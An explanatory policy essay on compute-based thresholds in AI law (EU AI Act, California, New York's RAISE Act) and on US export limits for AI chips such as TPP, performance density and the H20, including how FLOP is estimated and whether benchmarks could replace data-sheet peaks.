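New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislature's original version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version covers the same models as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also identifies "large" developers by revenue instead of computing.

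The state laws may not last. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state laws on AI development, including a similar law in Illinois, for three years. As of July 2026, the bill's sponsors had not introduced it in Congress.

### Estimating the count

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines let providers choose between two methods of estimating compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, peak performance and utilization, which is the accounting identity rearranged to give W. In the Commission's example, a language model took 370,000 H100-hours. At a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50%, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The architecture-based method multiplies the operations in one pass through the model by the number of passes. For large models that use all their parameters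 for every token, this comes to 6 × parameters × tokens.

Estimates should be accurate to within 30%, and providers have to document their assumptions. That margin is tight for the hardware-based method. If the H100s in the example had run at 20% of peak, the average that NVIDIA found in its own clusters, the true count would be 2.6 × 10²³, well under half the estimate. Providers who do not measure utilization on the chips themselves can easily be off by that much. The margin also means that a provider could in good faith report a count below the threshold, such as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a model whose true count was above it, at 1.17 × 10²⁵.

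The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a 4-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one. If it weighted each operation by its bits, as Epoch AI does when it compares chips, a developer could switch from 16-bit to 4-bit training, cut the legal count by up to three quarters, and still get nearly the same model. Equal counting prevents this and more closely tracks how much the model gains from the computation.

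Number format still matters in the hardware-based method, because the utilization has to refer to the same peak that the formula uses. DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. The H800 has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s in 16 bits and about twice that in 8 bits. A provider who assumed 40% utilization would get 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the 16-bit peak and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the 8-bit peak.

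The architecture-based method can be off by much more. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the 37 billion parameters it uses for each token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The Commission limits the formula to dense models, so providers of mixture-of-experts models have to count the operations themselves. *Training compute thresholds*, a study in a collection on the AI Act, also identifies complex architectures as a difficulty and calls for standard methods.

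For the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the Commission wants providers to count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the training of any model whose parameters they merged into it. If a developer trains on private text that another model wrote, the computing used to write that text also counts, even for samples the developer discarded. For example, a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token, at two FLOP per parameter, would need 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens, which is 40% of the threshold.

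Providers may exclude the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, the training of models that only score answers, and the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory. They may also exclude the compute used to train a larger model that they distill into a smaller one, and the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic text. Read literally, the exemption for public text would let a developer exclude the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example by publishing the data.

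California's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", but it does not mention synthetic data. The same project could therefore have a higher compute total under EU rules than under California's.

### What each factor does to the line

Better kernels and faster links between chips leave the count unchanged but make it cheaper to reach. NVIDIA's training software delivered 1,298 TFLOP/s per GB300 chip before three months of tuning in 2026 and 1,648 afterwards. The time needed to perform 10²⁵ FLOP is

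10²⁵ / (1,298 × 10¹² × 3,600) = 2.14 million chip-hours

with the older software and 1.69 million with the newer. On 10,000 chips, that is 8.9 days against 7.0, if the chips are as efficient in a system of that size. At an illustrative $5 per chip-hour, the bill falls from $10.7 million to $8.4 million. The model is the same and so are its legal duties, but more developers can afford to train one.

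Under New York's original $100 million condition, a few months of work on kernels would have taken an identical model out of the law's scope, because at the same price 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $107 million with the older software and $84 million with the newer. The amendment removed this problem.

Better algorithms and data don't change the price of 10²⁵ FLOP, but they let a developer train a better model with it. European negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold in December 2023. If the FLOP needed to reach a given quality have halved every 8.4 months since then, a model trained in December 2026 with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold, would match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP three years earlier.

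| Change | Chip-hours to perform 10²⁵ FLOP | FLOP needed for a given quality | Quality of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better kernels or faster links | Fewer | Same | Same |
| Chip with a higher peak | Fewer, if software keeps up | Same | Same |
| Shorter number format | Fewer | Same or slightly more | Same or slightly lower |
| Better algorithms or data | Same | Fewer | Higher |

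### Keep the line, move it or replace it?

The best-known defense of counting training FLOP is *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. They argue that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, that developers can estimate it before training, that outsiders can check it, and that no other available measure has all these properties. They recommend using it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Regulators should then use the results of that scrutiny, including tests of the model, to decide which safety measures it needs. They also expect regulators to update the threshold.

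The AI Act is close to this design. Its 10²⁵ threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. According to *Recital 111*, cumulative compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the Act entered into force, and the threshold should change with algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency.

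The main complaint about the current threshold is that it now covers too many models. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a way for providers to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year.

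The threshold is hard to update because the two obvious reasons for changing it require opposite changes. To catch every model above a fixed level of capability, it has to fall as algorithms improve. On the 8.4-month estimate, it would have dropped from 10²⁵ to about 5 × 10²³ over three years. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise with the largest training runs instead. At growth of 5 times a year, it would now be about 1.25 × 10²⁷, roughly 2,400 times the lowered threshold.

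European law supports both. The mention of algorithmic improvements suggests lowering the line, but the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models suggests raising it. California's legislature more clearly chose to track the frontier. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year how to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, but left those to future laws.

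A threshold that falls with algorithmic progress would also be uncertain, because the estimates of that progress are uncertain. Given the confidence interval for the halving time, the corrected threshold after three years could be anywhere from 4 × 10²² to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower end is below the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission first proposed 10²² for that test and raised it tenfold after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

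Machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker rejects fixed thresholds altogether in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a single number to stay valid, and that nobody can predict well which abilities appear at which scale. She points to small recent models that outperform much larger older ones. DeepSeek-V3, released a few months after her paper, is a good example. It was among the strongest open models of its time, with a third of the compute at which the EU's presumption starts.

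Hooker's proposals still use compute, but give it a smaller role. She suggests a relative threshold, which would cover the top share of models by compute at any time, and an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk. A relative threshold adjusts automatically, so regulators would not need to estimate algorithmic progress. But a developer planning a training run would need to know how much compute its competitors had used, and many of them do not publish it.

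Capability tests would go further by measuring what regulators care about, and they would catch a dangerous model no matter how little compute it used. The AI Act already makes capabilities the main criterion and uses compute as a stand-in until the Commission sets out tests. Progress on the criteria for designating models has been slow. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission moved these criteria down its list of priorities for the year.

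The US government has started to act on models' capabilities without using a compute threshold. According to Bullock, the White House called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test the hacking abilities of the most advanced models before release. In June 2026, officials used export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock thinks the episode shows the need for legislation, because officials had to improvise with powers Congress designed for other purposes.

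According to California's law, a good definition should let developers tell before training whether the law covers them, be simple to apply, and let outsiders verify the result. Those criteria favor a count of FLOP. A capability test fails the first because it needs a finished model. Its result also depends on how hard the testers try, and a developer who wants to avoid duties has a reason not to try hard. These are strong reasons to keep a count as the trigger for testing, but much weaker reasons to treat a model as safe because its count is low. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold therefore matters more as algorithms improve.

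### Computing after pre-training

Much of the work that makes a model useful happens after pre-training, the first long run on general text. EU and California rules both count the compute used in later training by the same developer. The European Commission treats a model and all later versions from the same provider as one model, so a model can exceed the EU threshold after its release. If pre-training took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a later round of reinforcement learning took 3 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the provider has to notify the Commission.

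A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. This rule exempts companies that make small adjustments, but small amounts of compute can have large effects. Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning and tool access in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

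Training thresholds don't count the computing a model uses to answer questions, which can partly replace a larger training run. The tradeoff in *GATE* implies that a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if a customer paid for much longer answers.

Faster serving software lets an operator run more reasoning for the same money, so it matters for inference in a way it does not for the training count. A legal threshold for inference compute would be hard to write, though, because the amount depends on each customer's use and the developer of an open-weight model never sees it. It is more practical to test a model with a generous inference budget, so that the result reflects what the model can do when someone spends heavily on running it.

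### Export limits on peak rates

Export officials have a simpler object to measure, since a chip's peak performance is on its data sheet before anyone trains anything. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that writes the export rules, uses a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak TFLOP/s × bits per operation

The official formula counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation and then doubles the result, which gives the same number as counting them separately. The formula uses dense peaks, and if a chip supports several formats, the highest value applies. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16).

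Weighting by bits stops a chip maker from changing a chip's TPP by quoting its peak in another format. Blackwell's TPP is 40,000 whether its peak is quoted in 16, 8 or 4 bits. The method works less well for newer chips that speed up only their shorter formats. GB300 has a TPP of 60,000 from its 4-bit arithmetic, 50% more than GB200, though the two have the same 8-bit peak and memory bandwidth.

BIS added a second measure, performance density, in October 2023. It is the TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern transistors. Without it, a company could split a powerful chip into halves that each fall below the TPP limit, and the buyer could reconnect them. Halving the chip halves both the TPP and the area, so the performance density stays the same. BIS required licenses for data-center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least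 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covered chips just below these limits.

Performance density replaced an October 2022 limit on the speed of the links between chips. NVIDIA had responded to that limit by making the H800, which has the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links that kept it just under the limit. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, with software written to work around the slower links.

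### The H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rules. It uses the same large die as the H100 but lacks most of its arithmetic capacity, which lowers both the TPP and the performance density. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which the lower tier began for a chip of its density. Its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 that would have put it in that tier at its TPP.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
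|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, 16-bit | 989 TFLOP/s | 148 TFLOP/s | 0.15 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB | 1.2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 1.2 |

For training, the rules worked as intended. If both chips ran at 40% of their 8-bit peak, performing 10²⁵ FLOP would take 23.5 million chip-hours on H20s and 3.5 million on H100s.

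Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip writes text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token. For a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters serving a single user, the H20 can read them 57 times a second and the H100 48 times, so the H20 writes text 1.2 times as fast with 15% of the H100's TPP. Reading a prompt is mostly arithmetic. At peak 8-bit speed, a 2,000-token prompt takes about 0.95 seconds on the H20 and 0.14 seconds on the H100.

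The H20's advantage shrinks as an operator serves more users at once, because the chip then has more arithmetic to do. With very large batches, the H100 would produce up to 6.7 times as many tokens as the H20. How much the H20 weakened the export limits therefore depends on what its buyers did with it. It was good for producing fast answers or long chains of reasoning but poor for training large models. Reinforcement learning falls between these uses, because much of that training consists of generating text.

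In April 2025 the US government closed the gap with a direct order. NVIDIA disclosed that it now needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government relented that summer and said it would grant licenses.

In January 2026, BIS published a rule that included a limit on memory bandwidth. Under the rule, officials consider applications to sell a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, whereas Blackwell meets neither, with 40,000 and 8,000 GB/s. The bandwidth limit affected how officials judged an application, while TPP and performance density still determined which processors needed a license. BIS had limited bandwidth once before, in December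 2024, but only for memory sold separately from a processor.

### Could a measured benchmark replace the peak?

A benchmark would reflect memory bandwidth, interconnect and software together. An export limit set in tokens per second on a standard model would have covered the H20 if the test required fast responses for each user. It would also avoid overrating chips like Vera Rubin, which has 2.3 times GB300's TPP but was on average only about 1.55 times as fast in MLPerf Training.

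Measured speed is hard to use as a legal threshold because it changes after the sale. GB300's training throughput on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,088 to 1,648 TFLOP/s between November 2025 and June 2026. Under a limit of 1,300 TFLOP/s, the chip would have been legal to export at launch and illegal seven months later. The early shipments would already have been abroad and able to run the new software. AMD's MI355X became more than a hundred times as fast on one model in 26 days. Exporters need a figure that doesn't change, which a data sheet provides.

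Sellers would also have an incentive to score badly. MLPerf's reviews guard only against tricks that raise speed. A company that wanted to pass an export test could submit inefficient kernels, withhold its best software until it got the license, or use the driver to slow the chip down. NVIDIA used this last method in 2021 to limit cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards, but within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model.

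Sellers would also lobby for the test workload on which their chips looked weakest, and could design their next chips to be slow on that workload. The choice matters because Vera Rubin's lead over GB300 per chip ranges from 1.4-fold in one training test to 28-fold in one provisional serving test.

Officials could avoid most of these problems by estimating speed from a chip's peak, its memory bandwidth and a program's FLOP per byte, which requires no software. BIS could set one limit for a program that performs thousands of FLOP per byte, which resembles training, and another for a program that performs two, which resembles writing text for one user. The H20 would score 15% of the H100's value on the training measure and 120% on the text measure. Limits on peak and bandwidth together, like those of January 2026, already come close to this. Neither version includes the links between chips,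 which matter a great deal for mixture-of-experts models, so officials would need a third limit for them.

Benchmarks could still serve as a check on those calculations. If anyone, including a customer or competitor, published a result far above what the specifications implied, officials would have grounds to re-examine the chip. A seller would not benefit for long from withholding good software, since the best result from any source would count.
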